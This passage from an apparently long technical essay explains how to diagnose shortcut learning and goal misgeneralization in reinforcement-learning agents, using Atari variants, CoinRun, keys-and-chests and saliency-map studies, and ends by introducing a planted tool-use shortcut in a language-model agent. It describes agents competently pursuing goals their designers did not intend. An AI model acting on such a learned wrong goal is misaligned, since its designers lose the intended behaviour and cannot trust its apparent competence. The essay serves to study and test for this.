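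The signed average still depends on which variants go into it. Among those available for these 15 games, one Phoenix variant takes away 50 points for every shot, and one Beam Rider variant doubles the enemies' speed. Even an agent with an excellent policy would lose points on both. Adding more variants like these would lower the average even if the agents stayed the same. The interval wouldn't reflect this, because it comes from resampling agents and rounds while keeping the same variants.

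The method of averaging can matter as much as the selection. In the 2025 study, DQN's performance changed by +300%, +9%, −14% and −21% on the four Star Gunner variants. The mean is about +69%, which suggests a great improvement, but the interquartile mean, which keeps only the middle two values, is about −3%, which suggests no real change. An evaluator couldn't tell from either average that DQN did much better when the flying enemies stood still and slightly worse when the mountains did.

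## Finding which cue or goal the agent followed

A diagnosis of "shortcut learning" is incomplete until it specifies the shortcut. For example, a developer who finds that the Pong agent follows the opponent's paddle can predict where the agent will move in untested variants and knows what to fix.

An evaluator can get from a drop in score to a named cue or goal in four steps:

1. List the cues and goals that could explain the agent's play on the original task, and write down what each would lead it to do on a variant.
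2. Change one cue and leave everything else alone.
3. Make a control change of about the same size that leaves that cue intact.
4. Put the cues in conflict, so that each calls for a different action, and record which one the agent follows.

The control change shows how much of a drop comes from unfamiliarity alone. Suppose an agent scores 100 on the original task, 85 after the control change and 20 after the change to the suspected cue. Roughly 15 points of the drop come from unfamiliarity and about 65 from the cue. If the agent had scored 25 after the control change, the cue would account for only about 5 points. This estimate is rough because two changes of the same size can disturb a network by different amounts. The evaluator should at least compare the sizes of the changes in the frames the agent receives, by counting the pixels that change and measuring how much their brightness changes.

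Conflict is necessary because ordinary play often can't separate two cues. Suppose a Pong agent aims its paddle at the height

*w*₁ × ball + *w*₂ × opponent,

where the weights measure how much it relies on the height of each object. An evaluator could try to estimate the weights from recordings by regression, the standard way of fitting such a formula to data. But if the correlation between the two heights is *r*, the variance of each estimate is

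1 / (1 − *r*²)

times as large as it would be if the heights were unrelated. At a correlation of 0.99 that factor is about 50, so the evaluator would need about 50 times as much play for the same precision. If the opponent moves at random, the correlation nearly vanishes, and a much shorter recording will do.

The evaluator should leave out any rounds of a conflict test that offer no real choice. When Langosco and colleagues offered their maze agent a yellow gem and a red line, they excluded the rounds in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem.

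### Recoloured objects in Breakout

The two recoloured versions of Breakout can serve as a cue change and a control. These are the scores that Blüml and colleagues report for all six algorithms:

| Agent | Ordinary game | Red bricks | Red paddle and ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 391 | 413 | 4 |
| IMPALA | 303 | 247 | 76 |
| M-DQN | 284 | 261 | 15 |
| i-DQN | 259 | 103 | 8 |
| DQN | 123 | 144 | 4 |
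| C51 | 41 | 23 | 2 |

For PPO, the two tests together rule out the explanation that any unfamiliar colour breaks the network. The agent coped with recoloured bricks, which fill a broad band of the screen, but failed when the colour change affected the paddle and ball, which take up only a few pixels. PPO may still use the bricks' positions, which stayed the same.

PPO's collapse is poor evidence of a shortcut, since the agent may just have lost track of an object it needs. The pair fits poor adaptation better, although Blüml and colleagues count this variant as evidence that agents learn the wrong policies. Another of their PPO agents supports this reading. It received a two-valued map of object positions, which contains no shades, and scored 259 on the ordinary game, 278 with red bricks and 256 with a red paddle and ball.

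The variant also recolours two objects at once, so the scores don't show whether PPO lost track of the ball, its own paddle or both. Recolouring each one separately would show which.

The red bricks are a good control for PPO, but i-DQN lost about 60% of its lead over random play on them. The intervals around its two scores don't overlap, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance variation between rounds. The shade of the bricks is therefore a cue worth investigating for i-DQN. An evaluator has to run the control on every agent, because a change that is harmless to one may harm another.

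Two Boxing variants come close to a conflict test. In the ordinary game, an agent could tell its own boxer from the opponent by shade or by position. When Blüml and colleagues swapped the boxers' positions, IMPALA still scored 94, but it scored −3 when its boxer turned red, so it evidently recognizes its boxer by shade. C51's score fell from 77 to −16 with the positions swapped and to −7 with the red boxer, so it seems to need both cues.

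### Two ways of stopping the traffic in Freeway

Freeway has two variants with stopped cars, and they give opposite results for different agents. The figures are successful crossings per round.

| Agent | Ordinary traffic | "Stop all cars" | "Stop all cars edge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31 | 7.6 | 39 |
| IMPALA | 33 | 35 | 11 |
| M-DQN | 34 | 0.4 | 40 |
| C51 | 32 | 0 | 34 |
| DQN | 27 | 0 | 6 |
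| i-DQN | 33 | 0 | 0 |

The "stop all cars" version also moves some cars to set positions. Blüml and colleagues' list of variants doesn't include the "edge" version. That version's name suggests that the cars stand at the edge of the screen, but the list doesn't confirm this, and there may be other differences.

Even so, the two versions show that four of the six agents don't depend on moving traffic to cross a road. PPO, M-DQN and C51 crossed at least as often as usual on the "edge" version, and IMPALA did so on the other. DQN and i-DQN did badly on both, so they may depend on moving traffic.

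A blocked or difficult road is not a good explanation either. People did well on "stop all cars". Nobody has tested people on the "edge" version, but PPO crossed 39 times and M-DQN crossed 40 times, so it must be possible to cross the road.

The remaining cue is probably the position of the cars. In real traffic, it makes sense to wait when a car is close to the crossing line, because the car will soon pass. An agent that learned this rule without taking speed into account would wait forever beside a parked car. Alternatively, the network may respond erratically to an arrangement of cars it has never seen. Recordings would help to tell these explanations apart, since an agent following the rule should stop at the same place every time. The evaluator could then move the parked car and see whether the agent walks on.

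PPO's score of 7.6 also has a wide interval, from 0 to 20. Perhaps one of the three trained agents crosses regularly and the other two don't, in which case they may follow different cues.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues applied the same method to goals in their best-known experiment. They used CoinRun, a game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ends the round. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, next to a wall. The agents trained with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, so memorizing a few routes would not have been enough.

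The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still competently reached the far end and usually ignored the coin. Agents from several training runs did the same.

At least three goals fit what the agent did in training, and it took two changes to the game to separate them.

| Test | Goal: reach the coin | Goal: reach the end wall | Goal: move right | Result |
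|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Went to the end |
| Coin moved | Goes to the coin | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Usually went to the end |
| End wall made passable | Has no reason to pass the wall | Stops at the wall or returns to it | Goes through the wall | Went through all 114 times it reached the wall |

"Move right" is the only one of the three goals that fits every result. Langosco and colleagues don't claim to have ruled out every other goal. Their argument only requires a plausible goal that differs from reaching the coin.

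PPO trains a network with an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward is still to come. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's predictions on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The predictions were much higher at the end of the level, but the coin made no significant difference anywhere, even where it had stood throughout training. This is the best evidence against the explanation that the agent was pursuing the coin but failed to recognize it in an unusual place, and so ran on to the end to look for it.

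The critic hadn't learned to use the coin, even in its familiar position. This is indirect evidence about the agent's behaviour, because the critic doesn't choose the actions. The critic's predictions are highest when the agent is touching the wall, but the actor runs straight through it, so an evaluator who had examined only the critic would have named the wrong goal.

### Moving some of the coins in training

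Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin moved in some of the training levels. Moving it in 2% of levels, or about 2,000 if they used the usual 100,000, made the agents much more likely to go for the coin, and moving it in a larger share helped more. The same network, trained the same way, can therefore learn to seek the coin when the coin isn't always at the end of the training levels.

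They separately measured how often the agent died or got stuck on levels like those in training, and how often it reached the end but missed the coin on levels where the coin had been moved. This is a reasonable way to track skill and goal, but the two rates come from different rounds.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it now and then, so the researchers calculated how often an agent would miss a coin it couldn't see. Even the agents that had always trained with the coin at the end missed it less often than that, so the coin had some effect on their behavior. Without this baseline, the researchers could not have told whether these agents were collecting the occasional coin by accident.

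The two per cent figure doesn't apply to every game. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a maze game where a piece of cheese was always in the upper right corner, and the agents later went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, the agents still relied on its usual location until the region was quite large. A few goals in completely different places may teach an agent more than many goals close to the usual one, though the two games differ in other ways.

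### Calculating whether behaviour has a goal

The definition of goal misgeneralization in the same paper has two conditions. The agent must get a low reward in the new situation, and a goal must explain its path better than a fixed rule does. For the second condition, Langosco and colleagues calculate the probability of the path under each explanation:

*P*(path | agent) = Σ *P*(path | goal *g*) × *P*(*g*)

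*P*(path | device) = Σ *P*(path | rule *d*) × *P*(*d*)

The first sum covers every goal the agent might have, each weighted by how likely it seemed beforehand. The second covers "devices", which are fixed rules that choose a move from what is directly in front of them. If the first probability is larger, the path counts as goal-directed. The evaluator can then ask which goal best explains it:

*P*(*g* | path) ∝ *P*(path | goal *g*) × *P*(*g*).

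In the small grid maze, a path to the goal's old position was roughly 8 million times as probable under the goal explanation as under the fixed-rule explanation. The probability of 0.9999 mentioned earlier comes from this calculation.

A program, rather than trained agents, generated these paths to imitate each type of failure, for example by taking the shortest route to the old position. The experiment shows that the calculation gives the right answer in clear cases. Langosco and colleagues did not apply the calculation to CoinRun, where it would be impractical. The evidence that the CoinRun agent has a goal is simpler. The agent gets past obstacles and enemies on its way to the same kind of place.

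### Keys and chests

In CoinRun, moving right always led to the coin during training. Langosco and colleagues' keys-and-chests game shows that a looser connection can be enough for an agent to learn the wrong goal. The agent collects keys in a maze and earns a reward only for opening chests, each of which takes one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so the number of keys limited its reward. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests.

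The agent collected every key before it opened the last chest, although it could use at most half of them. The extra keys earned it nothing, and collecting them delayed its remaining reward. Sometimes it even spent the rest of the round trying to collect the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner.

Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that the agent learned this goal because keys come up more often than rewards, which makes them easier to learn from. In the inventory mistake, the agent seems to respond to anything that looks like a key, including a picture of one it already has. This mistake is a failure of perception as well as a wrong goal.

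The score alone would be hard to interpret on this test, because a low score could also mean that the agent was slow, got lost or had trouble with a maze full of unfamiliar objects. A better measure is the number of surplus keys it collects while a chest is still closed, since an agent with the right goal has little reason to pick up any except those directly in its path.

### Competent pursuit of another goal

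Skilled pursuit of the wrong goal is better evidence of a wrongly learned policy than a low score is, because an agent that has lost its skill is unlikely to behave that way. As a made-up example, suppose such an agent gets past the obstacles to the end of a CoinRun level 5% of the time, and an agent that aims for the end gets there 90% of the time. One completed run is then 18 times as likely if the agent aims for the end. A missed coin hardly distinguishes the two, because both would usually miss it.

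This works only if the route demands some skill. On a flat, empty level, an agent that always pressed "right" would also reach the end. Similarly, in Pong, an agent can stay level with a motionless opponent just by keeping its paddle still. An evaluator could make the Pong test more demanding by moving the opponent's paddle irregularly and checking whether the agent's paddle follows it.

The evaluator also needs to name the other goal before running the test, because afterward they can find a goal to fit almost any failure. A goal chosen after watching one set of levels should predict what the agent does on a new set, as "move right" did when the end wall became passable.

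Because a lack of skill can hide a wrong goal, an agent that fails without pursuing anything recognizable gives only weak evidence against one.

### Maps of what the network responds to

All these tests require building new variants. Researchers can instead examine the network directly with an importance map, also called a saliency map, which colours each part of a frame according to how much it affects the network's output. Some methods calculate how much the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. Others alter a patch of the image and measure the effect. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output and divides it among the units of each earlier layer in turn until it reaches the pixels.

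The maps for Pong agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, which hid the shortcut. Delfosse and colleagues show such maps for DQN, and Blüml and colleagues describe the same pattern for PPO. For example, if the formula for the agent's aim gives the ball a weight of 0.2 and the opponent a weight of 0.8, moving either object changes where the agent aims, so a map highlights both. In ordinary play, with both objects at a height of 100, the agent aims at 100 and returns the ball. If the opponent stays at 100 while the ball arrives at 60, the agent aims at 92 and misses.

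The map in this example correctly shows that the ball affects the network, but it is a mistake to conclude from this that the agent follows the ball. Delfosse and colleagues note that, in general, a map marks something as important without showing why it matters or how the network uses it.

CoinRun has a similar problem. Langosco and colleagues' maps of the critic highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin. They concluded only that the wall seemed more important, because the coin might still have mattered somewhat. They had to compare images with and without a coin to find that the coin made no significant difference.

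*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2020) argues that a researcher who thinks such a map reveals an agent's strategy should change the relevant part of the game and check whether the agent responds as expected under that strategy. The paper found that researchers had verified only 7% of interpretability claims by experiment. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) cites this figure as a reason for combining maps with tests of behaviour. On this view, maps are useful for choosing what to test. If a map highlights the score display, for example, an evaluator has a reason to change the display and see whether the agent plays differently.

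### A more favourable case for maps

Beylier and colleagues followed that advice. They added up the importance of all the pixels belonging to each object, such as the ball or the bricks, and called the total the agent's "attention" to that object. They repeated this measurement on the same 50 images throughout training, so any change had to come from the network. The agents used four algorithms: PPO, its relative A2C, DQN, and QR-DQN, which predicts a range of possible rewards.

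In Breakout, all four types of agent first shifted their attention from the bricks and score display to the ball and paddle, before their scores rose noticeably. Later, DQN and QR-DQN gave the bricks about 60% of their attention, compared with about 20% for PPO and A2C. A reader couldn't have inferred this difference from the final scores, because QR-DQN scored about 400, much like PPO and A2C.

The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN lost nearly all of their score at points during training, while PPO and A2C were hardly affected. As a control, the researchers changed the score display and the wall above the bricks, which altered a similar number of pixels, and no agent's score dropped measurably. The maps had highlighted an object that mattered to DQN and QR-DQN but not to PPO and A2C. The control makes it unlikely that the scores dropped simply because the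 image had changed.

The PPO result agrees with Blüml and colleagues' table, where PPO did as well with red bricks as without. The DQN result doesn't, since their DQN agent scored 144 with red bricks and 123 without. The two teams used DQN agents from different sources, and the new colours may also have differed. Dependence on brick colour is therefore a finding about particular trained agents, not about DQN in general. It also isn't clearly a shortcut, because bricks are the targets in Breakout and a good player has reason to look at them. The only fault may be that the network can't recognise them in a new colour.

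Beylier and colleagues' other Pong-like experiment includes a proper conflict test. They trained A2C agents on versions of the game with two balls. In one version the second ball gave no reward, and in another the agent earned a reward each time that ball bounced off its paddle. They gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which an agent could reach either ball but not both. The agents mostly went for the ball that had received more attention in the maps. Swapping the balls' colours didn't change their preference, so they weren't choosing by colour. Agents trained with the unrewarded ball still went for it sometimes, and it had received some attention in their maps.

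A third experiment is less convincing because it lacks such a test. A simulated arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched the colour on a display. The agents paid more attention to the arm's position than to what they could see, and Beylier and colleagues suspected that they had learned where the buttons were and no longer looked at them. Agents trained with moving buttons paid more attention to the buttons, but they averaged −4.5 points, against 76.4 for those trained with fixed buttons. The comparison is therefore weak, because the agents trained with moving buttons largely failed to learn the task. A more direct test would be to move the buttons in front of an agent trained on fixed ones.

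The main patterns in Breakout and the two-ball game also appeared with three other ways of making maps, which is reassuring because different methods can highlight different things. But someone must choose the objects to measure in advance, and Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that totals for separate objects may miss relations such as distance and speed. This is a serious limitation for Pong, where the decision tree that exposed the shortcut acted on the distance between the two paddles.

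## Testing whether the agent lacks the skill

Once an evaluator knows which cue or goal an agent followed, they still need to find out whether it could have done what its designers wanted. Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the model still has the capabilities that the intended goal needs in the new situation, and its behaviour fits some other goal but not the intended one. Langosco and colleagues require only that the agent acts toward a goal and earns little reward, so their definition also covers an agent that competently does something else because it can't do the intended task.

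Shah and colleagues consider a model capable of a task in some setting if a developer can tune it to do the task well there in little time compared with learning the task from scratch. Tuning can mean training on a little extra data or, for a language model, changing the prompt. They call the definition provisional. It has no cutoff for how quick the tuning must be, so an evaluator has to set one before the test.

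By this definition, an agent can fail at a task and still be capable of it. The sphere-visiting agent got stuck near the top of the map when the experimenters turned its view upside down. If a little practice would have restored its normal movement, it had the skill and adapted poorly. If it would have needed as much practice as a new agent, it lacked the skill in that setting. Neither case is goal misgeneralization, because the stuck agent wasn't pursuing any recognizable goal.

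Sometimes an agent shows the skill during the failure itself, so no tuning is necessary. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on a small grid where it gained a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, each of which destroyed one monster. Training rounds lasted 25 steps and nearly always had monsters, so collecting shields was useful. In test rounds of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, and it got fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step rounds. The agent trained on 25-step rounds still collected some apples, so it had the skill. An agent trained on 100-step rounds, which sometimes continued after the monsters were gone, behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200-step rounds.

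### Training a fresh agent on the variant

The agent trained on 200-step rounds is a retraining control, an agent that learns the variant directly by the same method. It shows whether the method can learn the variant at all. In the 2024 *HackAtari* study, Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents for 10 million frames on either an original game or a variant of it, then tested both kinds of agent on the variant. At least three people also played each original game and its variant.

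| Game and change | PPO trained on original, playing original | Same PPO, playing variant | PPO trained on variant, playing variant | Random play on variant | People, original | People, variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still at times | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −20.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 |
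| Boxing, one arm disabled | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | −10.8 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 135 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Frostbite, still ice | 313 | 265 | 991 | 59 | 4,916 | 29,360 |

In Pong, the agent trained on the variant did slightly better than the other agent did on the ordinary game. The same method can therefore learn the variant, and added difficulty can't explain why the first agent fell to −12.6. An evaluator can also express the shortfall as a share of what a fresh agent achieves. If *T* is the score of the agent trained on the original, *F* the score of the fresh agent and *R* the score of random play, all on the variant, the share is

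(*T* − *R*) / (*F* − *R*) = (−12.6 + 20.1) / (18.1 + 20.1) ≈ 20%.

This differs from the performance change, which compares the agent with its own score on the original game. In Frostbite, the agent lost only 48 points when the ice stopped moving, but this easier version offered many more points. The fresh agent scored 991 on it, so the first agent got only about 22% of the available lead over random play.

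Kangaroo gives the opposite result. The agent trained on the ordinary game scored 0 without hazards, while people scored 12,200. But the fresh agent, which had no habits from the ordinary game, also scored 0, so the first agent's score can't be attributed to a bad habit learned in ordinary Kangaroo.

The likely cause is that neither agent ever found the points that remained after the monkeys and their points were removed. PPO makes an action more likely when it brings more reward than expected. If every round ends with a score of 0, as it did for random play on this variant, PPO has nothing to learn from. Delfosse and colleagues say that the original agents never learned to reach the end of the level because they saw no reward for it in training, which describes a missing skill. They also write that agents trained on the modified games consistently master the changes, but this isn't true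 of Kangaroo or Donkey Kong.

When both agents score 0, an evaluator can make the reward easier to find and train another fresh agent. Delfosse and colleagues trained agents on a version of Kangaroo that has no hazards and starts the player on a random floor, sometimes close to the joey. These agents learned to reach the joey. In another experiment, C51 failed to learn ordinary Freeway when it had to choose an action at every frame. It succeeded after training for 7 million steps with stopped cars and then 3 million with moving ones, so it could learn to cross the road once it had come across the reward.

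The length of training also matters. The Kangaroo agents in the 2025 study trained for 200 million frames, and a fresh agent trained for that long might find the joey even from the bottom floor. A control that trained for only 10 million frames can't rule that out.

Donkey Kong, where the player climbs toward the top of the screen while avoiding barrels, follows the same pattern as Kangaroo. People could still earn points without the barrels. They averaged exactly 50,000, with no spread between players, probably because the game limits the score. The average therefore doesn't measure how much easier the game became.

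In one-armed Boxing, the fresh agent scored 82.2, so PPO can learn to fight with one arm. But the change requires a new way of fighting, so even an agent that boxed well with two arms might need practice. People's scores also fell, but they varied too much to estimate the loss from a handful of players.

The retraining control shows that an agent can learn a variant, but not that a good player of the original could play it without practice. Suppose an evaluator swapped the "left" and "right" buttons. A new agent would learn this version as easily as the original, but any agent trained only on the original would fail, however good its policy. The Pong result is convincing because the moves that win the ordinary game also win the variant, and people scored about as well on both.

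Human scores leave it unclear whether the new Ms. Pac-Man maze is harder, because they rose in that maze in 2024 but fell in the larger 2025 study. In the control, the fresh agent scored almost as much in the new maze as the original agent had in the old one, so the new maze is probably no harder for PPO to learn. But the fresh agent may have memorized the new maze, so its score doesn't show that PPO can produce an agent that can navigate any maze.

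### Counting the steps to relearn

A relearning test applies Shah and colleagues' definition directly. The evaluator lets the trained agent practise on the variant, counts the steps it needs to reach a chosen score, and compares them with the steps a fresh agent needs:

saving = 1 − (steps for the trained agent) / (steps for the fresh agent).

If a fresh agent needs 10 million steps to reach 15 points on the Pong variant and the trained agent needs 1 million, the saving is 90%. A saving near zero means the earlier training didn't help, and a negative saving means it slowed learning.

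The comparison is unreliable when the task is very hard or very easy for a fresh agent. In Kangaroo without hazards, the fresh agent never scored, so a trained agent that eventually scored anything would count as capable. On a task that a fresh agent learns almost at once, even a skilled agent can't save many steps.

*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) measures a similar quantity, the average number of steps from a task change until the agent's performance settles. The average includes only runs that settled both before and after the change, so it leaves out runs in which the agent never recovers. Balloch therefore also reports how often agents recover, and an evaluator should do the same.

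In Balloch's experiments, which agent adapted better depended on how the task changed. In one task, a yellow key opened a door until the rules changed and only a blue key worked. Dreamer, an agent that learns a model of its world and practises inside it, adapted faster than PPO. In another task, deadly lava became safe to walk on, which opened a shorter route to the goal. PPO adapted to this change, but Dreamer never found the shortcut. Presumably it could walk straight ahead but had no reason to step on the lava again. An agent can therefore fail to relearn because it doesn't explore enough. Slow relearning was also a misleading sign of missing skill in Gamrian and Goldberg's retrained Breakout agent, because its old policy could still play once the frames were redrawn.

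Fast relearning is ambiguous too. The made-up Pong agent whose aim gives the ball a weight of 0.2 and the opponent's paddle a weight of 0.8 can already locate the ball and control its own paddle, so it may need only a little practice to shift the weights. An agent that always followed the ball but was disrupted by the motionless opponent may also need only a little, in which case both would show a large saving.

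The earlier expectation that an agent with a wrong policy will recover slowly holds only when the right rule is hard to learn from where the agent starts. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, a capable agent recovers quickly, and goal misgeneralization requires capability. So quick recovery is evidence against a missing skill, but it doesn't show whether the original policy was right.

An evaluator can learn more from the same practice by repeating the conflict test during it. If the Pong agent relied on the opponent's paddle, its weight on the paddle should start high and fall as its score rises. If it relied on the ball all along, its weight on the ball should be high from the start. After the practice, testing the agent against a randomly moving opponent would show whether it now follows the ball in general or has only learned to cope with a motionless paddle.

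### Measuring skill at the goal the agent seems to have

Both of these tests measure skill at the intended task. A reader called William_S, replying to *2-D Robustness*, suggested measuring how good the agent is at whatever it does in the new situation:

1. Infer a reward that would explain the agent's behaviour there, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning.
2. Train a new system on that reward until it does as well as the original agent.
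3. Count the training steps this takes.

The measure rates the original agent as more competent the more training steps a new agent needs to match it. For the sphere-visiting agent that followed the wrong bot, the inferred reward would be something like staying close to the bot. A new agent would need a lot of training to do this equally well among obstacles, so the measure would correctly rate the original agent as skilful. When the same agent's view was upside down, the inferred reward might be staying near the top of the map. A new agent could learn this quickly, so the measure would correctly rate the original agent as not skilful in that case.

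This test would give the wrong result in Pong with the motionless opponent, where an agent can stay level with the other paddle just by keeping still. A new agent would learn that quickly, so the count would be low even if the original agent had plenty of skill.

The inference in step 1 also needs an assumption about how goals produce behaviour. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lists the usual assumptions, including that behaviour is optimal for the reward. An evaluator who assumes this about a clumsy agent will infer a strange goal at which it looks perfect, because the evaluator has already assumed the competence that the method is supposed to measure. The proposal still seems useful for comparing agents whose apparent goal is obvious and demanding, such as running to the end of a CoinRun level.

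Some systems avoid the problem because their goal is written down. Another participant in the *2-D Robustness* discussion gives the example of robots that search for plans that score well on a reward their designers specified. In unfamiliar surroundings, they often choose bad plans because the search is too hard for them. An evaluator could give such a robot more time to search. If its plans then score well on the specified reward, the inadequate search caused the bad plans. Most Atari agents have no written goal, so the evaluator has to rely on their behaviour.

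### Giving the agent the objects directly

An agent may also fail because it can't recognize what is on the screen. In the clearest example, recoloured Boxing, the pixel-reading PPO agent's score collapsed, while the agent given masks marking the objects kept most of its score. Another of Blüml and colleagues' agents, which received a two-valued map of object positions, scored 96 whether its boxer was red or not. The pixel agent's fault is therefore in perception, since the red boxer has to make the same moves as before and agents given the boxers' positions can make them.

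The two-valued map was almost certain to work, since it looks the same whatever colour the boxers are. The success of the agents that use masks and maps means that a perception fault is enough to explain the pixel agent's collapse. It doesn't prove that the pixel agent had learned to box for the right reasons, because the other agents learned policies of their own.

When the two boxers swapped starting positions, the pixel agent still scored 57, but the agent with object masks fell to −53 and the one with the two-valued map fell to −65. The boxers look similar on a map without colours, so an agent using one probably tells them apart by where they stand. Changing the input removed the agent's dependence on colour but made it more dependent on position.

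Blüml and colleagues found that, across the 15 games that people also played, changes in appearance hardly affected object-centric agents, which receive objects instead of raw pixels. Agents that use decision trees did best, losing less than 30% on 9 of the 15. But every type of object-centric agent lost a lot on most of the variants that changed how the game plays.

In Freeway, for example, the agents with object masks and two-valued maps both made 33 crossings in ordinary traffic but none in either version with stopped cars, even though their inputs clearly showed where the cars were. Another object-centric agent crossed 41 times in both of those versions, so an agent that works from objects can cross in them. The two that failed had trained for only 40 million frames, against the pixel agent's 200 million, but their 33 crossings show that they had mastered the ordinary game.

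An agent with clean perception can still learn a bad policy. The Pong agent with the readable decision tree received a list of objects, including the ball, but followed the opponent's paddle. If an agent fails when given such a list, the evaluator can mostly rule out perception problems and look for a wrong policy or a missing skill.

### Changing the coordinates and keeping the reward

An object list usually gives each position as a distance from a corner of the screen. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when the list gives positions relative to one important object, called the anchor:

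relative position = object's position − anchor's position.

Relative coordinates give each object's position and speed relative to an anchor, which in Atari games is usually the object the player controls, such as the paddle in Pong. A cauldron five units to the right of the player in Asterix then has the same coordinates wherever the two are on the screen. With ordinary coordinates, the agent may have to learn the same response again for each place.

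With each kind of coordinates, the researchers trained a transformer, which can compare any object with any other, and a simpler network, which reads the whole list as one long row of numbers. They also trained a standard pixel agent. All used PPO with the same rewards for 40 million frames on 13 games, with five seeds each. On altered versions of ten of those games, relative coordinates cut the transformer's performance loss from 30% to 4% and the simpler network's from 62% to 7%. The pixel agent lost 7%.

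These figures come from an interquartile mean, which discards the largest losses and gains. They also use the lowest possible score in each game as the baseline, instead of the score from random play. Simple averages of the published results for each game are less dramatic. By that measure, relative coordinates cut the transformer's loss from about 16% to 12%, and the simpler network's from about 50% to 17%. The transformer with ordinary coordinates did much better on the altered versions of Amidar and Ms. Pac-Man than on the originals, which it had barely learned to play, and those gains offset severe drops in other games. The benefit for the simpler network is more dependable.

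Four of the ten games show where the coordinates mattered. Each cell gives the score on the original game, then the score on the variant.

| Game and change | Relative, transformer | Relative, simpler network | Ordinary, transformer | Ordinary, simpler network | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, stopped cars | 32, 32 | 32, 32 | 31, 8 | 31, 0 | 32, 32 |
| Pong, hidden opponent | 13, 14 | 18, 18 | 18, −20 | 18, −19 | 17, 17 |
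| Frostbite, still, aligned ice | 261, 215 | 288, 168 | 258, 118 | 516, 32 | 285, 46 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,449, 214 | 3,643, 241 | 217, 413 | 2,399, 128 | 3,907, 466 |

A faulty reward can't explain why the agents with ordinary coordinates did worse, because all the agents trained on the same rewards. Missing information is not a good explanation either. Subtracting one object's coordinates from another's gives the distance between them in both systems, since the anchor's position cancels out:

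(*p*₁ − *p*ₐ) − (*p*₂ − *p*ₐ) = *p*₁ − *p*₂.

The agents with ordinary coordinates therefore had everything they needed to learn the right rule. The form of the input affected what they learned.

For one kind of change, the results clearly point to poor adaptation. Derstroff and colleagues shifted everything on the screen by the same amount without changing the game. The agents with ordinary coordinates lost 50% (transformer) and 44% (simpler network) of their score, and the pixel agent lost 88%. The agents with relative coordinates lost only about 1% and 5%, as expected, because the shift doesn't alter their input. The other agents had learned responses that worked only in particular places, and nothing suggests that they had the wrong goal.

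Pong is harder to interpret. All the agents played the ordinary game well, so a difference in skill can't explain why only those with ordinary coordinates collapsed when the opponent disappeared. But the relative coordinates give the opponent's height relative to the agent's paddle as a single number, as they do the ball's, so the shortcut was as easy to learn as with ordinary coordinates. The agents trained on relative coordinates evidently didn't depend on it. This suggests that training produced a wrong policy with ordinary coordinates and a better one with relative coordinates. If so, the collapse was caused by a learned shortcut, even though changing the input prevented it.

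A more mundane explanation could be that the program fills a hidden object's place in the list with zeros. The missing paddle would then appear to be in the corner of the screen in ordinary coordinates, but level with the agent's own paddle in relative ones, which might do much less harm. Testing the same agents on the motionless opponent would help check this, because that paddle stays in the list. If the variant deleted the opponent only from the object list, the pixel agent could still see it, so its steady score of 17 would not be evidence about the shortcut.

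The researchers also helped the agents by choosing the anchor. In a simple game of tag, the transformer caught its target 22.4 times per round with the player as the anchor, but only 1.4 times with a fixed landmark, about the same as with ordinary coordinates. The method works when someone who understands the game has picked out the object that matters. It also relied on perfect object detection, so these results don't show that a pixel agent could learn the same policy unaided.

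Relative coordinates didn't help in Ms. Pac-Man, where every agent that had learned the first maze lost most of its score in the new one. The most likely explanation is that these agents had never learned to find a route through walls they hadn't practised on, since a PPO agent trained from scratch in the 2024 study learned a different maze about as well as the original. An evaluator should first check whether the object list includes the walls, because an agent that relies on a list without them can't see that the maze has changed.

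## The same tests on language-model agents

A language-model agent is a text-predicting network that uses tools, such as web search, by writing commands. Unlike with an Atari agent, an evaluator can tell it what has changed in a task, ask whether it understood, and try again with a different prompt (the text that sets out the task). If a better prompt alone makes the agent succeed, it already had the capability by Shah and colleagues' definition.

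The drawback is that evaluators seldom know what a language model was trained on, so they can't be sure that a test is zero-shot. The Pong agents had trained only on ordinary Pong, but a language model's training data includes a large part of the internet, which may contain the very variant an evaluator has just thought up.

### A planted shortcut

*Spurious Tool Use* avoids this problem by planting a shortcut in the last stage of training, which the researchers ran themselves. They started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and gave it web search and a Python interpreter. The training set had 500 factual questions, where searching usually helps, and 500 math problems, where running code usually helps.

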